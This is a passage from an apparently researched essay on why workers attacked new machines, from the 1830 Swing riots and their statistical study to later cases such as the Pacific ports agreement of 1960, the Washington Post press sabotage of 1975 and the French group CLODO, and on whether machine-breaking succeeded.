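1. Compare machines. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, after allowing for the other measured differences.
2. Compare riots. The parish with only heavy soil also had 0.218 fewer riots.
3. Divide the second number by the first. This gives 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4 riots for each recorded machine.

When Caprettini and Voth allowed for differences between regions, their estimate was 6.6. These estimates are about seventeen times as large as those from the ordinary regression. The link between soil and machines also has to be strong, because the method divides by the size of that link, and when the divisor is close to zero, small errors in it can greatly change the result. The F-statistic, the usual measure of this strength, was between 15.9 and 17.7, above the traditional minimum of 10.

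### How many riots did the machines cause?

The estimate of 6.4 riots per threshing machine is hard to take literally. It is so high largely because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these parishes (11%) had ever had one advertised. If that proportion held everywhere, there would be about nine real machines for each recorded one, and each real machine would account for about 0.7 riots. This figure is rough, because the parishes that were attacked may not be typical of all parishes with machines, but the effect of a real machine must have been far smaller than the published estimate suggests.

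The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine also implies more riots than took place. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, about 130% of the actual average of 0.308. Correcting for unrecorded machines does not change this, because nine times as many machines, each with a ninth of the effect, give the same total.

Sampling error could account for the excess. The standard error on the estimate of 6.4 is 1.6, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 3.2 and 9.5. At the low end, the machines would have caused just under two-thirds of the riots. The method also measures the effect only in places where the soil influenced whether farmers bought a machine. If those places were unusually prone to rioting, the average effect across the country would be lower. Soil may also have affected riots in some way unrelated to machines.

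Multiplying the ordinary regression's estimates by the same 0.062 machines gives only about 0.02 riots per parish, or 7 to 8% of the total. That is probably too low, because parishes with unrecorded machines are counted as having none, which makes the difference between parishes with and without machines look smaller. The evidence that machines increased unrest is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the increase, and they could have caused anywhere from under a tenth of the riots to most of them.

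### Could soil have affected riots in other ways?

The soil method fails if light soil encouraged riots for reasons other than threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth found no correlation between heavy soil and population density, occupations, the ratio of men to women, the share of farmland under cereals, spending on poor relief or distance from the first riots. This is reassuring, but the figures on crops cover only 3,859 parishes and those on poor relief only 1,251.

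They also checked whether light-soil parishes had been more rebellious before 1830, which would have made the machines a poor explanation for that year's riots. Soil made no significant difference to unrest in earlier decades, but there was little unrest for it to affect. Their newspaper search found only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829. Machines were already spreading in the 1820s, yet light-soil parishes were not detectably more rebellious in that decade. This suggests that machines alone were not enough to cause the riots and that something else about 1830, such as the bad harvests, was also needed.

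Those harvests are the most serious problem for the method. A parish that depended on wheat might have suffered more than others when the crop failed in 1829, whether or not its farmers owned machines. Looking at earlier decades can't rule this out, because the harm would have appeared only after the failure. Wheat farms also had stacks of grain for an arsonist to burn, and arson made up over 40% of the incidents. Caprettini and Voth control for how suitable each parish was for cereals in general, but their method singles out wheat. Some of the effect they attribute to machines may therefore be due to wheat farming, which would help explain why their estimate is too large.

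An analysis of attacks on threshing machines alone would help, but would not settle the matter either. People could only attack machines where there were machines, so a correlation between machines and attacks would be partly automatic.

### Other jobs and common land

A labourer who could easily find other work had less reason to riot. In Hirschman's terms, exit (leaving) was a substitute for voice (protest). To test this, Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres and split the parishes into two halves at about 74 kilometres. The relationship between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half.

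Threshing wages mattered more to labourers who had lost the use of common land through enclosure. Threshing machines were associated with considerably more riots in areas with a lot of enclosure than in areas with little.

Caprettini and Voth call both results "suggestive". When they divided the parishes, the F-statistic fell to between 2 and 3, which made the soil method too weak to use. They relied instead on ordinary regression, which has all the problems described above. They also had enclosure figures only for whole districts, so every parish in a district got the same value.

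The geography of the riots gives mixed support to the idea of exit. Norfolk had one of the manufacturing centres and was also one of the worst-affected counties. In the far north, threshing machines were common early, yet there was much less rioting. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, writes that by 1815 they were standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland. *The Threshing Machine*, an account of Northumberland, cites a survey that described them as "general" in the north of the county by 1797. It adds that some later writers may have exaggerated how common the machines were to show how progressive the county's farming was.

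Northumberland was far from all fifteen manufacturing centres, so moving to one of them can't easily explain why it was quiet. Farm wages were higher in the north than in the south, so labourers there may have been able to afford to lose some threshing work. If so, unrest depended on how much income people had left, and a nearby factory was only one possible source of it.

### How the riots spread

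Riots can cluster in one area because they have a common cause, such as low wages across a district. They can also cluster through contagion, when people riot because they learn of unrest nearby. The riots' locations alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but their timing can help.

In a 2021 article, Aidt, Leon and Satchell used the exact dates of the riots to count how many took place in each of 10,335 English parishes in each of the 40 weeks from 28 June 1830 to 3 April 1831. They then asked whether riots within 10 kilometres of a parish made riots in that parish more likely the following week. That is a walk of two or three hours, about as far as labourers usually went.

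The study compares each parish with itself at different times. A parish's soil, poverty and machines barely changed in 40 weeks, so they can't explain why it rioted in one week and not another. The study also controls for anything that affected the whole country in a given week, and for changes in each parish over ten-week periods. Earlier riots nearby account for most of what remains, although a sudden local shock that hit neighbouring parishes a week apart could still look like contagion.

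One more riot nearby led to 0.0029 more riots in a parish the next week, an increase of more than half over the average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. The average parish had 34 neighbours within 10 kilometres, so across all of them one riot led to about 0.10 more riots the following week, and about 0.13 over the longer run.

The effect was much stronger at the height of the unrest, in the middle weeks of the period, when a riot led on average to about 1.7 more in the surrounding area the following week. When each riot causes more than one other, the number of riots grows exponentially. That growth could not last, partly because a small parish soon ran out of targets, and the effect fell sharply after December.

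Some of the average effect came from riots that spread to a neighbouring parish and then back again. When Aidt and colleagues counted only the first riot in each parish, the effect was roughly half as large. Small incidents such as arson and threatening letters spread about twice as readily as large ones. A few people could start a fire almost anywhere, whereas breaking a threshing machine usually took a crowd and could happen only where there was a machine.

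### Fairs, coaches and newspapers

News of the riots seems to have travelled mainly by word of mouth. The evidence comes from the effect of riots within walking distance and from fairs, where country people came to trade and took home what they heard. Fair dates followed the calendar regardless of the riots, so fairs are a useful test of whether gathering people together made a difference.

Parishes near a fair had more riots in the week after it, but almost all of the increase was in areas that had already had riots. For example, news of concessions by the local authorities apparently spread at the Norwich fair on 27 November 1830, and two days later riots broke out in several parishes around the city.

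Newspapers and stagecoaches seem to have mattered less. In the 2021 article, riots spread no more readily into parishes near a coach stop or near a town that published a newspaper. Most farm labourers could not read, so they would have relied on others to tell them what the papers reported.

In the earlier working paper, by contrast, contagion was about 25% stronger near newspapers and over 40% stronger near coach stops. Parishes near coach stops also played a larger part when the riots accelerated in late October. Aidt and colleagues described the evidence on national news as mixed, partly because coach routes were densest in the south-east, where the riots began for other reasons. The later article measured nearby riots differently, and the change in results suggests that the finding about mass media is fragile. The evidence for local contacts and fairs is stronger because it appears in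 both versions.

Historians have also disagreed about whether the riots spread along main roads. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought the riots followed local paths rather than main roads. In 1979 the geographer Andrew Charlesworth mapped their data and concluded that main roads might have been important. He suggested that radical craftsmen in the towns and villages along them had helped spread the revolt.

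### Local organisers

Charlesworth's point about craftsmen has held up better than his point about roads. Aidt and colleagues had no list of local activists, so they used petitions sent to Parliament between 1828 and 1831 on slavery, Catholic rights and parliamentary reform as a proxy. Whoever wrote a petition and collected the signatures might also have helped to organise a riot. Riots spread more readily into parishes that had sent petitions.

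This evidence is indirect, because parishes that sent petitions also tended to have more people and more tradesmen, either of which might have made riots easier to start. But about 16% of the arrested rioters whose occupations are known were village craftsmen or traders, many of whom could read. Randall notes that later research on Kent and Sussex also suggests that Hobsbawm and Rudé underestimated the role of local radicals.

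There is no convincing evidence of a national organisation behind the riots. The court records name more than 1,600 people, which makes it unlikely that a few travelling gangs did everything. The riots also spread along the coach routes more slowly than agitators travelling by coach would have moved. Many of the riots were organised locally, with villagers agreeing on targets and demands, but the wave as a whole probably was not organised.

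### Economic causes and contagion together

If riots are contagious, a local grievance can cause riots well beyond where it begins. The working paper tried to measure this with a multiplier. Its model used each parish's total number of riots over the whole period, and estimated that a parish had 0.73 more riots when the average in the surrounding parishes was one higher.

Suppose that a local change causes one additional riot. In this model, that riot leads to another 0.73 riots in the surrounding parishes, each of those leads to 0.73 more, and so on:

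1 + 0.73 + 0.73² + 0.73³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.73) ≈ 3.7

On the actual map of parishes, the average total was 3.65 riots, made up of the original riot and 2.65 caused by contagion. A later study, *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021), used somewhat different data and estimated 3.15 additional riots.

Both multipliers are more than twenty times as large as the 0.13 additional riots in the week-by-week analysis. The weekly figure may be too low, because it leaves out riots set off by others in the same week. The multipliers are probably too high, because they come from comparing places rather than following them over time. Any cause that neighbouring parishes shared and the model omitted can therefore look like contagion. Neither model included threshing machines, which were clustered in certain districts. The figure of 2.65 is therefore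 best read as an upper estimate.

Contagion may also make the difference between 13.6% and 26.1% smaller than the machines' full effect. If a machine provoked a riot in one village, and a neighbouring village with no recorded machine copied it, the second riot would count as a riot without a machine.

Aidt and Leon-Ablan used twelve characteristics of 9,484 English parishes to examine where unrest was most likely to spread from neighbouring parishes. Parishes in cereal-growing regions had 0.111 more riots than others, which is half the average in their data. Threshing machines could explain part of this difference, but they were not among the twelve characteristics. Riots also spread more easily into cereal-growing parishes and into parishes with more farming families.

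Enclosure by itself had no clear connection with riots, but riots spread slightly more easily into enclosed parishes. This is compatible with Caprettini and Voth's finding that enclosure strengthened the effect of machines, since in both cases enclosure added to another cause of the riots. But the working paper gives a reason to doubt that enclosure mattered much. In many places the poor had never had rights to the common land, so they had little to lose when it was enclosed.

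Parishes with more likely leaders, such as craftsmen, traders and professional people, had more riots overall, as did parishes that had sent more petitions. But when Aidt and Leon-Ablan separated out the effect of nearby riots, these characteristics made a difference only where there was already unrest in the neighbourhood. Local leaders seem to have helped riots spread into a parish, but there is no sign that they could start one where the surrounding area was quiet.

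## Why have most new machines not been attacked?

Workers left most new machines alone because the machines did not threaten their livelihoods, or because growing industries soon offered them other work. Some workers who lost a great deal also did not attack machines, because they had no way to act together. Machine-breaking became rare in Britain after the 1830s as strikes took its place. In most later disputes over automation, workers fought about pay, staffing and job security without damaging anything.

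New machines and angry workers were often present together without any sabotage. Even in 1830, most parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. Someone who studies only outbreaks will miss these cases, and may conclude that a new machine and angry workers together usually lead to sabotage. The most useful cases are those where people in different places reacted differently to the same machine, because they help to show which conditions mattered.

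### Spinning jennies in Lancashire and Somerset

The first jennies were small and cheap, and one person could work them by hand at home. Crowds in Lancashire attacked jennies in 1768 and 1769 and pulled down weavers' houses that contained them, but grudging acceptance soon followed. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

Demand for labour probably explains much of the difference, since Lancashire's cotton industry was growing much faster than Somerset's woollen trade. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, better pay for weaving meant that some women and children no longer depended on spinning and were therefore unwilling to "rival a woollen jenny". The machine was a bigger threat in Cornwall, where spinners felt the competition in 1795.

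In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites that employers would spend the wages they saved by using machines on other kinds of work. By 1831 he had turned against threshing machines, because the labourers they displaced were doing "useless work with half a belly-full". His 1816 argument works only if new jobs appear where displaced workers can take them, and few had appeared in the farming villages of southern England.

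Who owned the machine also mattered. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, Yorkshire weavers regularly kept one or two jennies at home for their families to work, so the household kept the gain. In Lancashire, the rioters of the late 1770s spared jennies small enough for a cottage and destroyed the larger ones. History Cooperative adds that the crowd around Blackburn in 1779 demolished every carding engine, as well as machines powered by water or horses. At Birkacre, two attackers were shot dead and another drowned when the crowd first tried to destroy Richard Arkwright's mill, but the crowd came back and destroyed it.

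The choice of targets in Lancashire is better evidence about the effect of ownership than the contrast with Somerset, because the small and large jennies were in the same county and industry. But owning a jenny had not protected the weavers whose houses the crowds pulled down ten years earlier. People seem to have accepted the small machines only when cottagers owned them and the cotton industry had been growing for several years.

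### Scribbling engines in Yorkshire and the West Country

Scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning, met some opposition in Yorkshire in the mid-1780s, but workers there broadly accepted them afterwards. In the West Country, the machine provoked a riot at Bradford-on-Avon in 1791, and clothiers who later tried it elsewhere in Wiltshire and in Somerset met equally fierce resistance.

Griffin attributes this to the way each region organised the work. In Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that journeymen (trained workers without their own business) did in a small clothier's workshop, so the machine left them their other tasks. In the West Country, wealthy "gentlemen clothiers" directly employed men whose only occupation was scribbling, so the same machine took away their whole job.

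The distinction between tasks and jobs is also useful for AI. A program that does a fifth of five people's work could have the same effect on total labour as one that does all of one person's work, but the second case more closely resembles that of the West Country scribblers.

Neither comparison isolates a single cause, because both are between the north of England and the West Country. Weavers in the West had been rioting over pay since at least 1717 and had a long tradition of organising against employers. According to History Cooperative, they also rioted against the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving, at Trowbridge in 1785, in 1792 and several times between 1810 and 1813. This history could explain the resistance to both jennies and scribbling engines, so the two comparisons are not fully independent evidence.

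### Machines that left skilled workers in place

Printers seem to have accepted power-driven presses after 1815 with little trouble. Hobsbawm contrasts this with the later mechanisation of typesetting, which threatened to downgrade skilled printers on a large scale and provoked a fight.

Coal miners accepted new technology too. Between the early eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, innovations such as shot-firing (blasting the coal loose) greatly increased each miner's output but did not change the position of the hewer, who cut the coal. Hobsbawm found no important movement against these innovations.

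Coal is the stronger of the two cases, because miners were willing and able to break machinery. They had done so in strikes for nearly a century, and in 1831 strikers at Bedlington in the north-east wrecked a colliery's winding gear. They are therefore unlikely to have tolerated the new methods out of weakness or respect for property. But Hobsbawm's evidence is mainly that he had not heard of any serious trouble, and minor resistance often went unrecorded.

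### Displaced workers who could not resist

Hand spinning was one of the largest occupations that machines destroyed. The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* notes that discussions of AI and unemployment often cite handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators but overlook the spinners, whose case was earlier and more significant. Historians neglected the spinners partly because almost all of them were women and children who worked at home with simple equipment.

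People rioted against spinning machines in places such as Lancashire and Somerset, but these riots were few given how many jobs were lost. The Wiltshire spinners, for example, lost their jobs and did not immediately find new ones, but they were too scattered to make trouble.

Workers may not attack a machine even when it harms them, so a forecaster needs to know why there was no attack. The risk of sabotage has probably fallen if displaced workers have found better jobs, but if they are angry and isolated, it could rise once they have a way to find each other.

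### Machines that arrived in good times

Hobsbawm also attributed the lack of resistance to employers' tendency to buy machines when trade was good. Jobs were easier to find then, so opposition was weaker and slower to organise. By the time trade turned down, employers had recruited new people to run the machines. The hand workers, who were outside the factory, could destroy the machines that competed with them but could no longer control how employers used those machines.

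Machines also tended to spread slowly. Hobsbawm observes that a new machine was rarely an obvious way to make money, especially if it was expensive, and that many employers bought one only to keep up with competitors. Slow adoption gave workers more time to adjust, though Hobsbawm does not make that point.

The argument explains why machines often arrived peacefully, but not why they would remain safe. Power looms and threshing machines had been in use for years before the attacks of 1826 and 1830, which good times seem to have delayed rather than prevented. *The Industrial Revolution* also mentions riots at Bury in Suffolk during the depression of 1816, partly against jennies that had probably reached the area only recently. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about a period of calm that has not yet included a recession.

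### Why machine-breaking faded after the 1830s

Griffin calls the Swing riots the last great wave of machine-breaking in England. Historians have several possible explanations for the decline, but most fit its timing poorly.

The vote came too late to explain the decline of machine-breaking. The Reform Act of 1832 left out nearly all manual workers. Many working men in the towns could vote only from 1867, and most farm labourers only from 1884. Poor relief changed at the right time, but the Poor Law of 1834 made it harsher, which should have increased unrest if generous relief had been preventing it. The law did lead to riots, though mainly against the new system and its workhouses.

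Policing may have helped to keep machine-breaking rare, but it probably did not end it. Counties could set up professional police forces from 1839 but did not have to until 1856, so many of the districts where people rioted in 1830 had no such force for years afterwards. The authorities had also been using troops against machine-breakers long before these forces existed.

Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, although it restricted them again a year later. Riots still followed in 1826 and 1830, so legal status alone was not enough to prevent them. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia after they formed a union. The official offence was swearing a secret oath. Hobsbawm thought that workers needed time to learn the solidarity that a strike requires. He quotes Rinaldo Rigola, an Italian union leader who as a child had watched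 a woollen industry move into factories, and who described the earlier working class as "a crowd, not an army".

Factories made strikes easier to organise, because strikers could gather at one gate and see who was still going in, so workers had less need to break machines to stop production. Large mills were also harder to break into than village workshops, as the Luddites found at Rawfolds. This explanation fits the textile trades well, but not farming, since threshing never moved into factories.

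According to Hobsbawm, unions in most industries also stopped trying to keep machines out and instead tried to "capture" them, so that union members would work them at union rates. But unions adopted this policy unevenly after the 1840s, and it became general only after the mid-1890s, long after the big riots had ended.

Workers also continued to use sabotage as a bargaining tool after the big riots declined. During the strikes of 1842, crowds in Lancashire stopped the steam engines at many mills. In Sheffield in the 1850s and 1860s, union members disabled the equipment of workers who would not pay their dues. The attackers wanted to enforce a strike or union rules and had no grievance against the machines themselves.

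Factories and effective unions are the most convincing explanation for the decline, at least in manufacturing. Sweden went through a similar change at a different time, with spontaneous riots giving way to organised strikes in the late nineteenth century as factories spread and unions began to form. Most Swedish men could not vote until after 1909, so the vote can't have caused the change there either. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of unions from those of factories.

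### Electrification and strikes in Sweden

Sweden also provides the best statistical evidence on how workers with modern unions reacted to a major new technology. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) examines strikes in 2,470 parishes as electricity reached them. The share of parishes connected to the grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to over 40% by 1916.

Because electricity companies might have chosen to serve places that were already industrial and prone to strikes, Molinder and colleagues concentrated on 192 parishes along a line joining two large hydroelectric plants. The state had chosen the plants' sites mainly for their waterfalls and their place in a national network, so the parishes in between got electricity largely because of where they were.

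The study compared how strikes changed in these parishes with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effects of fixed differences between parishes and of national events such as the general strike of 1909. Before the line was built, the two groups did not differ significantly in their number of strikes.

After parishes joined the line, strike activity rose by about 11% and the number of workers on strike by about 42%. The 11% understates the change because Molinder and colleagues added one to each parish's number of strikes before calculating percentages, so that they could include the many parishes with none. For a parish with the average of 0.3 strikes per four-year period, the result would mean about 0.15 more strikes, an increase of roughly half. In a simpler version of the analysis, the chance that a parish had any strike rose by about eight percentage points.

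Most of the additional strikes were demands for higher pay. The estimate was almost 10% for these "offensive" strikes and 3% for "defensive" strikes against wage cuts or layoffs. Defensive strikes were much rarer to begin with, so their proportional increase may have been just as large. The reasons strikers gave are stronger evidence. In the whole dataset, which covers 1891 to 1920, Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes that might have been attempts to block new technology.

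Electrification also increased the local labour force by about 11% and moved people out of farming. Strikes increased in industry and services, where employers wanted more workers, but not significantly in agriculture. Molinder and colleagues conclude that electricity gave many workers a stronger bargaining position, which they used to ask for more.

The Swedish farm workers contrast with the English Swing rioters of 1830. Electric motors could replace hand threshing in Sweden, the same work the rioters had tried to protect. The new industrial jobs may have allowed Swedish labourers to leave farm work, as Hirschman's idea of exit would predict. But farm workers were hard to organise and had no lasting national union until 1918, so they may have been unable to strike even if they wanted to.

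The study can't rule out sabotage, because the official statistics did not record violence. Some violence certainly occurred. In 1908 someone bombed a ship in Malmö that housed British strikebreakers, though the attack targeted the strikebreakers rather than machines.

### The Pacific ports agreement of 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the American west coast had considerable control over how employers loaded ships. Their union, the ILWU, enforced a 2,100-pound limit on each crane load. The usual gang in a ship's hold had eight men, and often four worked while the other four rested. Employers wanted to end these practices and bring in new machinery.

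The union's leaders decided in 1957 that they could not hold out forever and would do better to sell their consent. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) sets out the deal they reached in October 1960. Employers could use labour-saving devices and smaller gangs as long as this did not make the work unsafe or too heavy. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million.

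The fund paid for pensions and other benefits, and it guaranteed a minimum weekly income to fully registered dockworkers if new methods reduced their hours. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade. In return, the union promised to keep working during disputes. Employers could cut their payments to the fund by up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised stoppage.

Carlsson criticises the deal in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* and estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so the workers received roughly one dollar for every seven that employers saved. More than a third of the members voted against it. Younger men were especially critical, and had reason to be, since the $7,920 retirement bonus was for men over 62. Carlsson describes hostile graffiti and angry union meetings, but no damage to equipment.

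Many of the complaints were about workload rather than machines. According to Air Freight News, the union accused employers of simply giving the men heavier loads, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other machinery to make the work easier.

The early years were also easier than anyone had planned for. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives figures from the employers' association:

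| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons handled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 |

Between 1960 and 1966, the cargo moved per hour of work rose 40%, but trade grew so much that total hours rose too. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, and the union paid out most of it in bonuses. The guarantee ended that year and had hardly been tested.

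Hours then fell as container ships spread, and in July 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that lasted 134 days in total. They wanted a new work guarantee and control over container work, and they disagreed with employers about wages and permanent jobs for skilled crane operators. The settlement included a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. The timing suggests that the peace of the 1960s depended on growing trade as well as the agreement, though lost hours alone can't explain a strike with four main issues.

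On the east coast, employers and the dockworkers' union failed to reach a similar deal. *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* describes how employers in 1962 tried to reduce the standard gang of 20 men and the union refused to discuss anything else until they dropped the demand. The resulting strike closed every port on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The west coast agreement may explain why there was no major strike there in the 1960s, but it can't fully explain why there was no machine-breaking, because east coast dockworkers had no such agreement and their next option was an ordinary strike.

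### The Washington Post presses in 1975

A strong union did not prevent sabotage at *The Washington Post*. The pressmen's contract was due to expire on 30 September 1975, and management had promised to take a hard line on the union's staffing rules, known as "manning clauses". The dispute was mainly about these rules rather than any new press, according to Fifth Estate's *Strike & Sabotage at Wash. Post*, an account sympathetic to the workers.

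Washington Area Spark's *The Washington Post Strike at the Crossroads, December 1975* (2012) reports that the pressmen had planned to keep negotiating and to support a strike by the smaller machinists' union. The machinists called off their strike at the last minute, and the pressmen's leaders decided not to strike immediately. Early on 1 October, a fairly small but organised group of pressmen damaged the presses anyway and injured a manager.

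This was a modern example of collective bargaining by riot. The newspaper depended on its presses more than on anything else, and the pressmen's jobs depended on them too. The episode also shows that a few union members can act without waiting for their leaders, even when the union has a contract and experienced negotiators.

The pressmen lost support they badly needed because of the damage. In CJR's *Lessons from a Washington Post labor dispute* (2019), Eugene Meyer, then a reporter at the paper, recalls that the violent start of the strike dominated the debate among newsroom staff, who voted to cross the picket line. Meyer thinks their decision may have doomed the strike from the outset. The publisher, Katharine Graham, later hired replacements, and the pressmen's union was broken. *Striking pressmen arrested at AFL-CIO headquarters* reports that fourteen pressmen received sentences ranging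 from fines to a year in jail.

The paper's printers, a separate group from the pressmen, had lifetime job guarantees, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they took part in the sabotage. The guarantees may not be the reason, because the printers' contract was not the one expiring that night and they had no comparable dispute over staffing.

### CLODO and attacks without a trade dispute

Between 1980 and 1983, a French group called CLODO attacked computer companies and other computer users, mostly around Toulouse. Its name stood for a committee for "liquidating or diverting" computers. The first attack, in April 1980, destroyed material at the offices of Philips Informatique. At least seven more attacks or attempts followed, most of them in 1980, on targets including an insurance company and a government office.

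CLODO had no wage demand, so no employer could have ended the attacks by offering better terms. *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante* (Tréguer, 2019) places the group among far-left activists who objected to computers as tools of capitalism and the military. In an interview with a French magazine, its members claimed to work in computing. If that was true, they had technical skills in a growing industry, and the conditions that kept other workers from attacking machines did not stop them. But nobody identified them, so the claim can't be checked.

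HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* likewise traces modern anti-technology extremism (violence justified by opposition to technology itself) to political and environmental movements. Displaced workers hardly feature in its account. Labour-market conditions may help predict sabotage by workers, but they are much less useful for predicting sabotage by a small group like CLODO, which needs neither a grievance at work nor wide support.

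### Conditions by case

The table compares the main cases. "Job intact" means the workers most affected kept their position and most of their work, and "unclear" means the sources are inconclusive. Several entries are judgements based on thin evidence.

Whether workers kept their jobs best separates the peaceful cases from the violent ones, but there are exceptions. The Wiltshire spinners lost their work and did not riot, and some of the pressmen in Washington damaged the presses while they still had their jobs.

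| Case | Growing demand for labour | Workers owned the machine | Job intact | Effective union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jennies, Lancashire, from 1768 | Yes | Often | No | No | Short riots, then acceptance |
| Large jennies, Lancashire, 1778–80 | Yes | No | No | No | Crowds destroyed them |
| Jennies, Somerset, 1776–81 | Weak | Unclear | No | Unclear | Riots and a long delay |
| Spinning machines, Wiltshire, late 1780s | Not at first | No | No | No | No disturbance |
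| Scribbling engines, Yorkshire, 1780s | Unclear | No | Mostly | Unclear | Some opposition, then acceptance |
| Scribbling engines, West Country, from 1791 | Not at first | No | No | Unclear | Sustained resistance |
| Power presses, from 1815 | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Little trouble |
| New coal-mining methods, 1700s to mid-1800s | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | No important resistance |
| Threshing machines, southern England, 1830 | No | No | No | No | Widespread attacks |
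| Electrification, Swedish industry, 1907–20 | Yes | No | Mostly | Often | More strikes, very few against machines |
| Electrification, Swedish farming, 1907–20 | Elsewhere | No | Often not | Rarely | No clear rise in strikes |
| Pacific ports, 1960–66 | Yes | No | Yes, for registered men | Yes | Negotiated change |
| *Washington Post*, 1975 | Unclear | No | Under threat | Yes | A small group damaged the presses |
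| CLODO, 1980–83 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Repeated attacks for political reasons |

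## Did breaking machines work, and did punishing it?

Machine-breaking sometimes worked. It won pay rises, though they seldom lasted, and it kept some machines out of particular districts for ten years or more. It did not stop industrialisation. Troops could often end an outbreak in the places they guarded, but there is little sign that hangings prevented later outbreaks.

### Wage concessions

The weavers of the West of England won the clearest victory over pay. Clothiers, the merchants who ran the cloth trade, had been giving them longer pieces to weave without paying more. In November 1726 the weavers rioted in Bradford-on-Avon, Trowbridge, Melksham and Frome, and soldiers killed a man. The government suspected that supporters of the exiled Stuart royal family were behind the unrest and sent an MP, Giles Earle, to investigate, but Earle blamed some of the clothiers. According to British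 History Online, more than 1,100 weavers signed a petition, the Privy Council (the king's advisers) helped the two sides reach an agreement, and Parliament made it law. Hobsbawm writes that the weavers got very much what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology.

The law required clothiers to pay by the yard, and in Wiltshire they seem to have done so from then on. But it did not set the rate, and in 1738, at the start of another depression, a crowd cut the warps in looms around Trowbridge and attacked a clothier accused of lowering pay. This time the authorities hanged three of the leaders. The usual rate for weaving the best broadcloth then stayed at about 1s. 3d. a yard until the end of the century. Hobsbawm would count that as a success, because employers constantly wanted to cut wages. But the cost of living rose a great deal over those sixty years, so weavers on the same rate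 were worse off.

Miners in Northumberland burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. Later, the threat of destruction alone may have been enough to protect wages. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether owners could cut wages on the Tyne and Wear without risking "the destruction of all the mines", and he said he thought they could not. Lists of attacks leave out gains won by threat alone. Hobsbawm estimates that about half of the recorded disputes of miners and sailors in the north-east ended in victory or an acceptable compromise, though nobody can tell how many of them a peaceful strike would have won.

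Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, counts the pay rises that followed the Nottingham frame-breaking and the Swing riots as short-lived successes. In West Chiltington, Sussex, road workers marched to the magistrates on 4 December 1830 because their parish had already gone back on its agreement.

### The Wiltshire shearmen in 1802

The shearmen of Wiltshire had more lasting success against machinery. Clothiers in neighbouring Gloucestershire had been using gig mills on fine cloth since the 1790s and were taking trade from Wiltshire. The Gloucestershire workers had left the gig mills alone, but in January 1800 someone attacked the cloth of a firm near Stroud that had pioneered the shearing frame. According to the Tolpuddle Martyrs Museum, local employers offered a large reward and the authorities hanged Joseph Stephens, who warned others not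 to avenge him.

When trade declined, the Wiltshire clothiers began to copy their rivals, and in April 1802 two of them introduced gig mills at Warminster. The shearmen went on strike. The strike spread to other mills, and the strikers threatened men who kept working. Over about three months, people sent threatening letters, cut down one clothier's trees, destroyed loads of cloth, and burned hayricks, barns and kennels.

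The strike then reached Staverton, where John Jones had a new six-storey factory. Jones asked for soldiers and installed shearing frames, which Griffin calls provocative. A crowd attacked the factory, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows. Attackers set fire to other mills and later returned to Staverton. The shearmen also argued in court that the machines were a public nuisance, but they lost.

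Hobsbawm writes that the authorities never discovered who was behind the attacks. But they arrested a shearman named Thomas Helliker, held him in jail through the winter and hanged him on 22 March 1803. He insisted he was innocent and gave no evidence against anyone. Trowbridge Museum's *Research Spotlight Thomas Helliker* concludes that nobody can know whether he was telling the truth, but that he almost certainly knew who had been at the mill. Other shearmen carried his body home across Salisbury Plain and regarded him as a martyr.

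Wages rose for a while in some places, and many owners stopped using their new machines. Griffin finds that, apart from the keenest innovators, clothiers did not adopt gig mills or shearing frames for several years. Petitioners claimed in 1816 that Trowbridge had had none of these machines during the war but that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". This was an exaggeration, as the local firm of J. & T. Clark had a gig mill in 1804. But the Clarks stopped finishing their own cloth in 1808, a year of renewed violence, and bought a shearing frame only in 1816. Shearing frames then spread quickly through the town, about fourteen years after the attacks.

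The delay probably had other causes besides the shearmen. Gig mills were hard to use on fine cloth made from dyed wool, and clothiers could send cloth elsewhere for finishing. Wartime demand was also strong enough for clothiers to prosper with the old methods. Between 1825 and 1830 some factories introduced a rotary cutter that displaced still more workers, apparently without disturbance.

### Other delayed machines

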